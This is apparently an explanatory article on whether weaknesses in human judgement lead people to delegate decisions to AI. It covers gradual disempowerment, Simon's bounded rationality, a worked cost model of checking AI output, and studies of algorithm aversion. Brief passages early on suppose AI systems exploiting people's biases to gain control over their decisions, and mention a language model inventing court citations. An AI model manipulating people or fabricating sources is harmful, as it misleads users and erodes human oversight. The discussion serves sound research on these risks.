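# How weaknesses in human judgement could lead people to hand more decisions to AI

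## The claim and the terms it uses

Delegation to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting a machine make or carry out a decision that a person could have made. The practice is older than AI. A thermostat decides when to run the boiler, and a navigation system picks the route. AI has widened the range of decisions that people can hand over. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions in ordinary language, can offer an opinion on almost anything. Many products now also use them as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks for people.

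Several writers on AI risk expect people to hand more and more decisions to AI systems as the systems improve, and some of them attribute this partly to human psychology. People decide with limited time, attention and knowledge, and they make some predictable errors. The claim is that these weaknesses lead people to delegate more than they otherwise would, one small step at a time, and that a capable enough AI system could exploit them to gain control over more decisions.

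### A pension fund in three steps

An employee's workplace pension might offer a choice of twenty funds. In her first year she asks a chatbot what the funds invest in and how their charges differ, and chooses one herself. The next year the pension provider's website shows her a suggested fund, and she accepts it by pressing a button. The year after that, she gives an agent access to her account and tells it to keep her savings in suitable funds. The agent moves the money when it calculates that another fund would be more suitable, and she gets an email afterwards.

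Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe five roles that the user of an agent can take. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with it. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads, an approver signs off on what the agent proposes, and an observer watches. The employee starts as an operator, becomes an approver and ends as an observer. Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability, since they can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action. Better AI therefore doesn't by itself turn operators into observers, because people still have to decide to build and use agents that work with less user involvement.

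At each step the employee does less of the deciding and finds it harder to notice a mistake. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists features of a task that affect how safely it can be delegated, including how hard the result is to verify and whether it can be undone. Pension decisions are hard to verify because the result takes decades to arrive and a bad year may be bad luck. A trade may also be impossible to reverse, or reversible only at a loss. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) adds that AI systems give few warning signals when they go wrong. Damage to a shovel is visible, for example, but an unsuitable fund recommendation reads as smoothly as a suitable one.

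### Where the claim comes from

The wider worry is called gradual disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* to describe a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state, in contrast to the abrupt takeover often discussed in AI safety. They observe that these systems serve human interests partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Voting and consumer choice give people some explicit control, and being needed gives them more. If AI can supply the labour and the thinking, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their votes and purchases may also count for less. Losses in one area can cause losses in another, since economic power shapes politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually lose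 influence in a way they cannot in practice reverse.

In this argument, people hand decisions to AI mainly because of competition and institutions. A manager may misjudge nothing, see clearly that an automated purchasing system makes odd mistakes and leaves her staff with less say, and still install it because rival firms have cut their costs with one. Kulveit and colleagues mention that AI could exploit cognitive biases, but their main argument does not depend on it.

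*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the word "enfeeblement" for the gradual loss of people's individual abilities through many small decisions to delegate, each of which seems rational in isolation. It describes a loop in which people lose skills, depend more on AI as a result, and then lose more skills.

Another version of the argument, found in online discussions of AI safety, treats human cognitive weakness as a cause in its own right. On this view, evolution favoured minds that save effort over accurate ones, so people share certain errors. Because machines are good at finding and using patterns, a system that deals with millions of people could learn these errors and exploit them far more consistently than any human salesman could. Small individual errors are also said to add up inside institutions. The argument's list of biases includes present bias (giving extra weight to immediate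 costs and benefits) and confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes). The argument includes no experiment that links either bias to delegation.

That is a serious gap, because neither bias obviously makes people delegate more or less. Present bias might lead the employee to press the button without reading the fund's fact sheet, since reading it takes an hour today. It might equally lead her to put off setting up the agent for years. Confirmation bias might make her accept a suggestion that matches her own hunch and reject a better one that does not.

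The part of the claim about exploitation has a similar gap. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025) argues that algorithms can work out people's biases from their clicks, histories and preferences, and then use those biases to steer them towards, for example, a purchase, a vote or adherence to an idea. Steering someone towards a particular fund is different from getting her to hand over the choice of fund permanently, so evidence that algorithms can steer people's choices is at best indirect evidence that they can get people to hand those choices over.

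Delegation must also be extensive to amount to disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that individually reasonable delegations could together weaken the institutions people use to challenge decisions or change objectives. But it uses the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases where people have lost their influence over decisions and objectives and have no realistic way to restore it. Neither dependence nor temporary delegation qualifies. An employee who can revoke her agent's access to the account, and who still has a basic understanding of funds, has lost very little.

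There are also good reasons to delegate. In *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, Collins (2026) says he has argued for handing more decisions to AI, because research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 has found that statistical prediction can outperform human judgement in some domains. He also fears that competition between companies and states could push people out of decision-making altogether. Any test of the psychological claim has to allow for good reasons to delegate, since a person who hands a decision to a better decision-maker may not be making an error.

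### What the terms mean

Writers define delegation differently. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to execute a task. For Tomašev and colleagues, it also involves responsibility and accountability for the outcome. In the pension case these are separated, because the agent receives the authority but the employee bears the loss. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026), which includes a retirement allocation among its examples, uses a stricter test. Under this test, a person delegates when she adopts an AI's recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with little verification, little comparison with alternatives or little thought, but not when she asks for background information.

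The plain definition at the start of this section is wider, because it applies however carefully the person behaves. In the first year the employee makes the choice herself, so she has not delegated it. When she presses the button, she delegates the selection of a fund, whether or not she looked into the suggestion. When the agent moves her money, she has delegated the execution too. The care she takes has a separate term, checking, which means spending effort to find out whether a machine's output is right before acting on it, for instance by comparing the suggested fund's charges with those of two others.

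Reliance means acting on a machine's output, whether or not one has checked it. It is a behaviour, while trust is a state of mind. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people also rely on machines to save time or reduce their workload, so reliance does not simply rise and fall with trust. For example, the employee may press the button without much trust in the website because she has a train to catch.

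Overreliance is harder to define. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it commonly means adopting a system's output when the output is wrong, or delegating to the system when that is undesirable. One of their examples is a group of lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations that a language model had made up. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses nearly the same definition and gives the example of a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis without comparing it with the patient's symptoms.

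These examples are convincing because the person could have caught the error. Counting wrong outputs alone can mislead. Suppose that a tool picks a suitable fund 95 times in 100, and that employees who choose alone do so 80 times in 100. If a hundred employees always follow the tool, five will end up with unsuitable funds, and a count of wrong outputs accepted would record five cases of overreliance. Yet the same employees would have made twenty bad choices by themselves. Whether they relied too much on the tool depends on whether checking would have caught enough of the five errors to be worth the effort. Overreliance is therefore more usefully defined as relying on a machine when a person could expect beforehand that checking it or deciding alone would give a better result. An employee who ignores this tool on principle shows the opposite failure, underreliance. Buijsman and colleagues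 expect both failures where a system gives its users no sign of when it is likely to be wrong.

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores part of the information. "Pick the fund with the lowest charge" is a heuristic, and so is "take whatever the assistant puts first". Neither is an error in itself, and people with limited time need such rules, as the economist Herbert Simon argued in his account of bounded rationality. A cognitive bias is a predictable departure of judgement from a stated standard of correctness. The standard must be stated because otherwise calling a judgement biased only expresses disapproval, and because a judgement that breaks a rule of probability may still serve a person's purposes well enough.

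### Three separate questions

Arguments about AI and human weakness often treat three claims as one: that people judge badly, that bad judgement makes them delegate decisions to AI, and that they delegate more over time. Each could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Researchers can test whether people judge badly by setting tasks with a known right answer and checking whether the mistakes lean in one direction. For example, they could ask people to estimate how much of a pension lump sum a charge of 1% a year removes over thirty years. By arithmetic, the answer is about a quarter. If most people guessed far too low, that would be a predictable error, but it would not show whether they would let an AI choose their pension fund. Someone who thinks charges hardly matter might delegate the choice because little seems to be at stake, or might see no need for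 help.

To test whether bad judgement causes delegation, researchers need experiments that change the suspected cause and keep the AI the same. They could give half the participants too little time, or correct the overconfidence of half of them, and then record who hands the decision to the AI and who checks its work. They also need to measure how well the participants and the AI each perform, so that they can tell mistaken delegation from sensible delegation.

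Surveys cannot do this, but they can show what people say they want. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults with experience of AI to rate nine tasks from a pool of 45, one from each of nine areas of life, including personal finance. People wanted more automation where they trusted the agent more, wanted the AI to take the lead, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money. They wanted less where they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. Expecting to save money is an ordinary reason for delegating, but the survey did not test whether that expectation was accurate.

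Among the usable written replies from people open to some automation, 66% asked the AI to help or work alongside them and 48% asked it to do the task or take action itself, though a reply could count under both. Only about 9% explicitly kept review, a veto or the final say for themselves. That might mean that few people plan to check the AI's work, or only that few thought to mention it. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno find the same limitation across the field, where most studies record intentions, willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter.

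To find out whether people delegate more over time, researchers need to follow the same people, ideally through records of what they did with a product. Wheeler and colleagues questioned each person only once, so the link they found between past use and a wish for more automation could mean that use makes people more willing, or that willing people started earlier. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a related gap. Nobody has yet established that making chatbots seem human causes people to keep handing over mental work, and the paper calls for controlled studies and for studies that run over time.

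Ibrahim and colleagues used three language models to identify which of 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database involved people relying on AI without adequate verification or supervision, and counted a case only if all three models agreed. The number of such incidents rose between 2015 and 2025, but there were also more AI systems and more people using them, so the rise does not show that the average user became less careful.

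Even a clear rise in delegation by the same people could have several explanations. The machine may have improved, in which case a careful person would delegate more. Buijsman and colleagues give the example of a programmer who loses some ability to write code unaided but produces better code with an assistant than she ever did alone, which may be no problem. The product may also have changed. If the pension provider removes the approval button and lets the agent act by default, delegation will jump immediately, even though the customers' psychology hasn't changed.

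## Bounded rationality and when delegation pays

An employee who hands her pension choices to an AI agent may be making a mistake or sensibly saving herself some work. Telling which depends on how a person with limited time and knowledge ought to decide. Herbert Simon's theory of bounded rationality is the usual starting point for that question.

### Good enough instead of best

Economists in the 1950s commonly modelled choice with "economic man", who knows his options, ranks every outcome consistently and calculates which option is best for him. Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, explained that such a chooser must put a value on every possible outcome and know either what each option will lead to or how probable each result is. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed replacing economic man with a chooser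 who has only the information and computing power that people really have. The phrase "bounded rationality" came later, in a 1957 collection of his papers, according to Competition Policy International.

Simon's main simplification was the aspiration level, the point at which an outcome becomes acceptable. In one of his examples, a person selling a house considers only offers of at least $15,000 satisfactory. A sensible seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but Simon answered that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller may have to accept or reject each one before she can compare it with the next.

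He also worked out that a fully informed seller should set her acceptance price each day at the amount she can expect to get by waiting. If waiting is worth $15,500 on average, she should take $15,600 today and refuse $15,400. But to calculate the value of waiting, she needs to know the probability of every offer on every later day. A seller without this information can ask a high price at first, watch what people offer and adjust. Simon thought people found this kind of adjustment good enough and could manage it in a wide range of practical situations.

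Satisficing means searching until an option is good enough, then stopping. It can save a lot of work. Simon tried it on two positions from the middle of a chess game, where sixteen moves, eight by each player, might allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. Because he looked for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100 variations in each position.

People who easily find satisfactory options tend to raise their aspiration level, and people who keep failing lower it, although a persistent person may look for further options first. People can also hold a separate aspiration level for each thing they care about. Someone comparing jobs might set a minimum salary and a minimum standard of climate without deciding how much pay they would give up for a better climate.

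The pension employee would be satisficing if she decided that a fund must charge less than 0.5% a year and hold shares from several countries, and took the first fund that passed both tests. Her choice would depend partly on the order of the list. Simon noted that he had no theory to predict the order in which people examine their options, except where the environment sets it, as it does for the house seller. A pension provider's website or a chatbot can also set the order.

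### A castle with glass doors

Simon's companion paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), shifted the focus from the person choosing to their surroundings. In a chapter of his autobiography, posted online as *Models of my life 3*, he retold its mathematical model as a short story. A man called Hugo lives alone in a castle with innumerable rooms, a few of which contain a meal. Each room has four or five glass doors, which lock behind him but let him see five or six rooms ahead. When he is hungry, he looks through each door in turn. If he sees a meal, he walks to it. Otherwise he goes through one of the doors and looks again. He spends about three hours a day on this and has never come close to starving.

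Hugo's chance of finding food depends heavily on how far he can see in the castle. Suppose that every room has four exits, that the paths never rejoin, that he can see five rooms ahead along every path and that one room in a thousand has food. Each time he goes through a door, 1,024 new rooms come into view, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of them contains a meal. If he could see only one room ahead, he would see four new rooms each time and need about 250 moves on average to find a meal, which is about 42 hours of walking at ten minutes a room. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the 1956 model, also shows that vision matters when resources are fairly rare.

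Hugo's simple rule therefore works because it suits the place where he lives. Simon compared the mind's computing abilities and the structure of its surroundings to the two blades of scissors. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, complains that critics often consider only one of the two. Miłkowski (2016), in *Models of Environment*, adds that the mind's internal design still matters, because it stays the same across environments and limits how well a person can adapt to any of them.

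Trusting well-written advice is a simple rule that works reasonably well where only knowledgeable people write well about a subject. A language model writes fluently whether or not its answer is correct, so a reader who applies the same rule to its answers can do worse.

Hugo's troubles begin when he develops a taste for French bread. He starts walking past meals that would once have satisfied him, so his daily search takes longer.

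### Are heuristics a source of error?

Two schools of psychology have studied the simple rules that people use. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman treated these rules mainly as a source of predictable error. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), they described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring. People start from a number and adjust too little, even when the number is plainly irrelevant. Researchers have since catalogued many more such effects, and Gulati, Lozano and colleagues put the total at about 200 in *BIASeD* (2022).

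Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues asked instead how well simple rules perform in the settings where people use them, an approach they call ecological rationality. One of their rules, "take the best", compares two options on the most informative clue available. If that clue does not separate them, the person tries the next clue, and so on until one does. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested the rule on twenty sets of real data, with questions such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. On cases that had not been used to set it up, the rule was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the clues together. Regression had fitted the original cases better, but some of what it fitted was noise.

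The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an error. Tversky and Kahneman described a politically active woman called Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. About 85% of one group chose the feminist bank teller, which cannot be more probable, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Gigerenzer objected that "probable" has several everyday meanings, and he doubted that probability theory applies to a single case like Linda's. When researchers ask how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description, far fewer people make the mistake. Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that they had reported this improvement themselves in 1983, and that other biases persist when the questions are about frequencies.

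Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs trace the dispute to different readings of Simon in *Satisficing* (2022). In their account, Kahneman and Tversky kept the traditional standard of rationality and blamed departures from it on people's minds, while Simon studied situations where the conditions for that standard do not hold. They quote his remark that "Bounded rationality is not irrationality." Gigerenzer is a party to the dispute, so this history isn't neutral, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* groups the researchers similarly, with Simon and Gigerenzer under changing the standard and Kahneman and Tversky under people's failure to meet it.

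Artinger and colleagues suggest when each approach is appropriate. Under what they call risk, a person knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as in roulette. Calculation then sets the standard, and satisficing can fall short of it. Other problems, such as chess, have clear rules but too many possibilities for anyone to work through. They use the word "uncertainty" only for problems where nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance. In the last two kinds of problem, a simple rule can outperform a complicated one.

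Delegating to a machine can involve either calculable risk or uncertainty. A company that has tested an invoice-reading tool on 10,000 invoices knows roughly how often the tool makes mistakes, so it can calculate whether using it is worthwhile. Someone choosing who should manage her savings for the next thirty years mostly faces uncertainty, and a simple rule such as "never give an agent access to money I can't afford to lose" might serve her better than an elaborate estimate.

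### Counting the cost of thinking

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths offer a way to bring the two schools closer together. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), they propose judging a mental procedure by the expected value of its results minus the expected cost of the time and mental effort it uses. The best procedure is the one with the highest net value among those a human mind can carry out. A researcher using this method first describes the problem people need to solve, then specifies which procedures are open to them and how much time and effort each one takes. She works out the best procedure, compares it with what people do and revises her assumptions if they differ.

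On this view, anchoring can result from using the best available procedure. DesPardes' *bounded rationality being rational while also being human* uses the example of people estimating a date, which is actually 1788, by starting from 1776. Suppose that each mental adjustment halves the remaining error, and that making one is as unwelcome as being wrong by two years. The first adjustment removes six years of error and the second removes three, so both are worth making. The third would remove only a year and a half, so a person using the best procedure stops at 1785. Her answer is consistently biased toward the starting date, but she would gain nothing overall by thinking longer. This reasoning doesn't justify every bias, since someone who stopped at 1776 would do better to keep adjusting.

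A researcher who decided how much effort thinking takes only after seeing people's mistakes could make almost any mistake look like the best use of limited effort, so assumptions about effort need some independent support.

Simon considered a similar idea in 1955, writing that if the value of a better option and the cost of finding it were both measurable, one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence in searching. His main point, however, was that people generally do not know these costs. Callebaut also warns against reducing bounded rationality to ordinary optimisation with search costs added. Lieder and Griffiths do not require people to calculate the optimum themselves, because evolution and learning could have led them to roughly the right procedures. Their method is most useful to an observer who knows the costs and wants to measure how far someone's behaviour is from the best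 that person could have done. Decisions to delegate can be measured in the same way.

### The delegation rule

Take a self-employed gardener who has to file a tax return every quarter. She can prepare it herself, have an AI system prepare it and check the result, or have the AI prepare it and file it unread. Each option costs her some effort and carries some risk of a mistake. The comparison needs six quantities:

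- *k* is the effort of doing the work herself.
- *h* is her own error rate.
- *e* is the machine's error rate.
- *L* is the loss from an error.
- *c* is the effort of checking the machine's work.
- *d* is the chance that a check catches an error that is there.

If she does the work herself, she spends *k* and makes an error with probability *h*, so the expected cost is *k + hL*. If she delegates without checking, she spends no effort and the machine makes an error with probability *e*, so the expected cost is *eL*. If she delegates and checks, she spends *c*, and an error gets through only if the machine makes one and she misses it, which has probability *e*(1 − *d*). The expected cost is then *c + e*(1 − *d*)*L*. The delegation rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected cost.

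Checking is worthwhile when the loss it is expected to prevent, *edL*, is greater than the effort it takes, *c*. Doing the work herself is better than delegating and checking it when *k + hL* is less than *c + e*(1 − *d*)*L*.

Suppose the gardener would pay £10 to avoid preparing a return (*k* = 10) and £4 to avoid checking one (*c* = 4). She gets 3% of her returns wrong (*h* = 0.03), an error costs her £200 (*L* = 200) and a check catches 80% of the machine's errors (*d* = 0.8). Preparing a return herself then costs 10 + 0.03 × 200 = £16. Delegating with a check costs 4 + 40*e*, and delegating without one costs 200*e*.

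| Machine's error rate (*e*) | Own work | Delegate and check | Delegate unchecked | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | £16 | £20 | £80 | Own work |
| 0.20 | £16 | £12 | £40 | Delegate and check |
| 0.05 | £16 | £6 | £10 | Delegate and check |
| 0.02 | £16 | £4.80 | £4 | Delegate unchecked |
| 0.01 | £16 | £4.40 | £2 | Delegate unchecked |

Working alone and checked delegation break even when 16 = 4 + 40*e*, which gives *e* = 0.30. Checked and unchecked delegation break even when 4 + 40*e* = 200*e*, which gives *e* = 0.025. So the gardener should work alone while the machine gets more than 30% of returns wrong, delegate and check while its error rate is between 30% and 2.5%, and delegate without checking below 2.5%.

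If the machine's error rate falls over a few years from 40% to 20% and then to 2%, a gardener who follows the rule will go from doing the work to approving the machine's work and then to filing it unread. The pension employee went through the same stages. The gardener has made no error of judgement, although an observer who saw only the growing delegation and the disappearing checks might suspect laziness or misplaced trust.

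The rule also favours delegating to machines that are much worse than the person. A machine with a 20% error rate makes nearly seven times as many mistakes as the gardener, but she still does better to delegate and check. Four per cent of her returns will then contain an error, compared with 3% if she did them herself, but the saving in effort outweighs the difference.

A more accurate machine can lead to more errors. When its error rate is 2.6%, the gardener checks its work, and about 0.5% of the returns she sends are wrong. When the rate improves to 2.4%, she stops checking, and 2.4% of them are wrong. Her own expected cost falls slightly, from £5.04 to £4.80, but anyone else relying on her returns being right would be worse off.

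The gardener's best choice depends heavily on how many of the machine's errors she catches when she checks. If she caught fewer than a quarter, checking would never be the cheapest option in this example. She would do her own returns until the machine's error rate fell to 8%, and then file the machine's returns unread.

The rule assumes that the gardener can correct any error she catches without further effort or expense, that she does not enjoy preparing her returns, and that she will not lose the skill if she stops. It also treats *d* as constant, although people may become worse at catching errors as errors become rarer.

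### A model with an employer in it

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) analyses the same three options for an employee and adds an employer who cares about the results. The employee can choose how hard to check the AI's work. More effort catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. An employee who finds an error has to redo the whole task.

Including this repair in the calculation narrows the range of machine error rates at which checking is worthwhile. If the gardener had to prepare a return herself whenever she caught an error, with her usual effort and error rate, she would delegate and check when the machine's error rate was between about 2.7% and 23%, instead of between 2.5% and 30%.

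Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice is always one of three: do all the work herself, delegate all of it unchecked, or delegate all of it and check. Splitting the work does not help her in the basic model, because each task she delegates brings the same expected gain or loss. If she gains by delegating one task, she gains more by delegating them all. A small change in the AI system or in her ability to check can therefore cause a large change in her behaviour. When they add a penalty that rises steeply with the amount delegated, her behaviour changes more gradually.

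Delegating to an AI may benefit a worker but harm her employer. In the paper's illustrative settings, getting a task right instead of wrong is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer, who also loses 0.3 units for each unit of effort the worker spends. The worker gets 75% of tasks right. Suppose she spends one unit of effort on each task and is very poor at spotting the AI's errors. If the AI gets 65% of tasks right, delegating would save her 1 unit of effort but lose her 1.4 units through additional errors, so she keeps doing the work. If a new version gets 70% right, she would lose only 0.7 units through additional errors, so she delegates everything and checks nothing. The employer then loses 1.3 units through errors and saves 0.3 in effort, ending up one unit worse off even though the AI has improved and the worker is unbiased.

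The result can be the opposite for a worker who is good at checking. She can let the AI do the work and catch enough of its errors to benefit both herself and her employer. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between good and bad checkers. In their model, an employer who can observe checking can also pay for it, which leads more workers to check.

A set of chest X-ray diagnoses illustrates how the model might be fitted to real data. The example uses one clinician and 38 cases, and counts a case as correct only if the answers on all 14 possible conditions match those of experts. The clinician got 17 cases right alone and the AI got 14. With access to the AI's output, the clinician got 15 right and took about a third less time per case. Fitting the model to these figures gives an estimate that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors, although checking took up most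 of the time spent on the assisted cases.

If only time and errors count, the delegation rule has the odd result that checking the AI's answers is never this clinician's best option, however much errors matter. Accepting the answers unread would be best if errors mattered little, and working alone would be best if they mattered a lot. But the scores are only one to three cases apart, so chance could easily account for the differences, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of the method, not a test of the model. The exercise does show that a study of excessive reliance needs to measure the pair's joint score and the time taken, as well as the separate scores of person and machine.

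### Where a bias can enter

Growing delegation and less checking can both be rational, so neither is evidence of bias. A person's decision is biased only when she misjudges or leaves out one of the six quantities. For example, someone who considers the £10 of effort she will save but not how often the machine goes wrong has left out *e*.

Huang and colleagues examine one such misjudgement, in which a worker is wrong about how accurate the AI is. If she overestimates its accuracy, she delegates too much, and the employer is worse off in more cases. If she underestimates it, she does more of the work herself, which reduces both the gains and the losses from having the AI.

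Each psychological mechanism that could affect delegation distorts particular terms of the rule. The table shows an example of each kind of distortion in the gardener's case.

| Term | Mechanism | Example of a distortion | Effect on the gardener |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e*, too high | Algorithm aversion | She believes 0.40 when the truth is 0.05 | Works alone, at a cost of £16 instead of £6 |
| *e*, too low | Algorithm appreciation; a long run of correct results | She believes 0.02 when the truth is 0.05 | Stops checking, at a cost of £10 instead of £6 |
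| *h*, too low | Overconfidence | She believes that she never makes errors | Works alone whenever *e* is above 0.15, instead of 0.30 |
| *k* and *c*, too high | Dislike of mental effort; present bias | Effort now feels twice as costly as it is | Stops checking below 0.05, instead of 0.025 |
| *L*, too low | Shifting responsibility to the machine | She feels only a quarter of the loss | Stops checking below 0.10, instead of 0.025 |
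| *d*, too high | Overconfidence about catching errors | She believes that she catches every error | Delegates and checks however bad the machine is |

Some of these distortions make people delegate less. In the two examples about *e*, distrust costs the gardener £10 per return and excessive trust costs her £4. Different assumptions would change these amounts, but there is no general reason to expect people to lose more by trusting machines too much than by trusting them too little.

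Several mechanisms need more explanation than fits in a row of the table. Mental effort is a real burden, so a person who avoids it is biased only if she gives it too much weight. The same is true of responsibility. If an accountant has agreed to pay for any mistakes, the gardener's loss is smaller, and she is right to check less. She may regret her own errors more than the machine's, or less, and in either case a single value of *L* is too simple. A default, the option that takes effect if she does nothing, changes the effort that each choice requires. Skill loss is outside the rule because the rule covers one task at a time. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models it separately.

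Even a careful person would struggle to estimate some of these terms, as Simon's argument about unknown costs would suggest. Suppose the gardener wants to be 95% confident that the machine's error rate is below 2.5% before she stops checking. Her checks catch only 80% of errors, so if the rate were exactly 2.5%, she would find errors in only 2% of returns. To reach that confidence, she would need to check about 150 returns in a row without finding an error, which would take more than 37 years at four returns a year. In practice she has to judge the machine by other evidence, such as published tests, other people's experience, the one mistake she happened to notice or how competent its work looks.

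## Why people resist or prefer a machine's judgement

People who judge a machine by its reputation and the few mistakes they notice, as the gardener has to, could trust it too little or too much. To find out which, researchers need to compare the machine's performance with that of the person it would replace. They have been doing this for some tasks for almost a century.

### Statistical rules against experts

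In 1928 the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess of 3,000 offenders released from three prisons. For each offender, Burgess counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and number of previous offences, favoured success on parole. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They did slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, call this the earliest such comparison they know of.

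In 1954 Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of statistical and expert prediction, and the statistical method had equalled or beaten the experts in every one. Grove and Meehl later collected 136 studies of predictions about health and human behaviour, including diagnoses, parole violations and business failures. They counted a study as a win for one side if its lead was at least as large as the gap between 60% and 50% correct. The statistical methods won 64 studies, the experts won 8, and the other 64 were too close to call. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies, and never had less. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), the full report of this analysis, found that the formulas were about 10% more accurate on average.

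According to Kuncel (2013), earlier reviews consistently found that people gather information well but are less good at combining it into a decision. Experts seem to share this weakness. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia that used a scale of 30 items, many of them the kind of impression that psychiatrists form when they examine a patient. Adding up the items with fixed weights predicted the outcome correctly for about 81% of 343 patients, while the psychiatrists' own overall predictions were right for about 45%.

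This record strongly supports delegating some predictions, but nearly half of the 136 studies were close to ties. Grove and Meehl thought ties should count in favour of the formula because it usually costs less, which is also a reason to delegate under the delegation rule.

### People and AI together

Many professionals replied to Meehl that they would use both methods. Grove and Meehl thought this avoided the question, because someone reading an offender's file still has to decide how to combine the facts in it. Experiments have since tested one way of using both, in which a person sees an AI's answer and then makes the final decision.

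Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They reported differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. The combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger, but beat both by 0.46 when the person was stronger.

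One experiment in the collection kept the AI's accuracy and the pool of participants the same across several tasks. The AI alone was right 73% of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. For identifying birds, the figures were 73%, 81% and 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the AI.

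The hotel figures imply that some resistance was misplaced. Anyone who accepted every answer from the AI would have scored 73%, so people who scored 69% must have rejected more right answers than wrong ones, by about four in every hundred reviews. They may also have accepted many wrong answers, since the same person can trust an AI too much on one review and too little on the next.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI. This time AI agents found and read the studies and extracted the results, and the researchers checked small samples. By late October 2026 the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. So there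 is no sign that newer AI has closed the gap, although the margins of error are wide and peer-reviewed experiments tend to test models that are no longer the latest.

In the update, combinations of people and generative AI also beat people alone by a wide margin when the AI was the stronger party, but not when the person was. Adding an AI may therefore help a stronger human less reliably than the bird experiment suggests. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments could explain this.

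People might also learn when to overrule an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of the 2024 data, suggests that telling people afterwards whether they were right helps, particularly if the AI also explains its answers. The drawback is that feedback also shows people the machine's mistakes.

### After the machine makes a mistake

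Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played business school admissions officers, using real application data to forecast how past students had ranked among their classmates. Before making ten forecasts, they chose whether all their earnings would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's, at a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. Before this choice, one group had watched the model make 15 forecasts and seen the true results, another had made 15 forecasts themselves, a third had done both, and a fourth had done neither.

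People who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it outperform them. The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. In one study, the effect remained when participants chose between the model and another person's forecasts, so pride in one's own work can't be the only cause.

Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver who leaves her usual route and arrives twenty minutes late will probably shrug it off. If her GPS had suggested the detour, she might hesitate to follow its directions next time.

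A single mistake is weak evidence against a machine. A machine that is right 90% of the time has a 79% chance of making at least one mistake in 15 attempts, so anyone who rejected machines at the first mistake would soon reject most good ones. People should judge a machine by whether it makes more mistakes than the alternative. But some people in these experiments recognised that the model was better on average and still chose the human.

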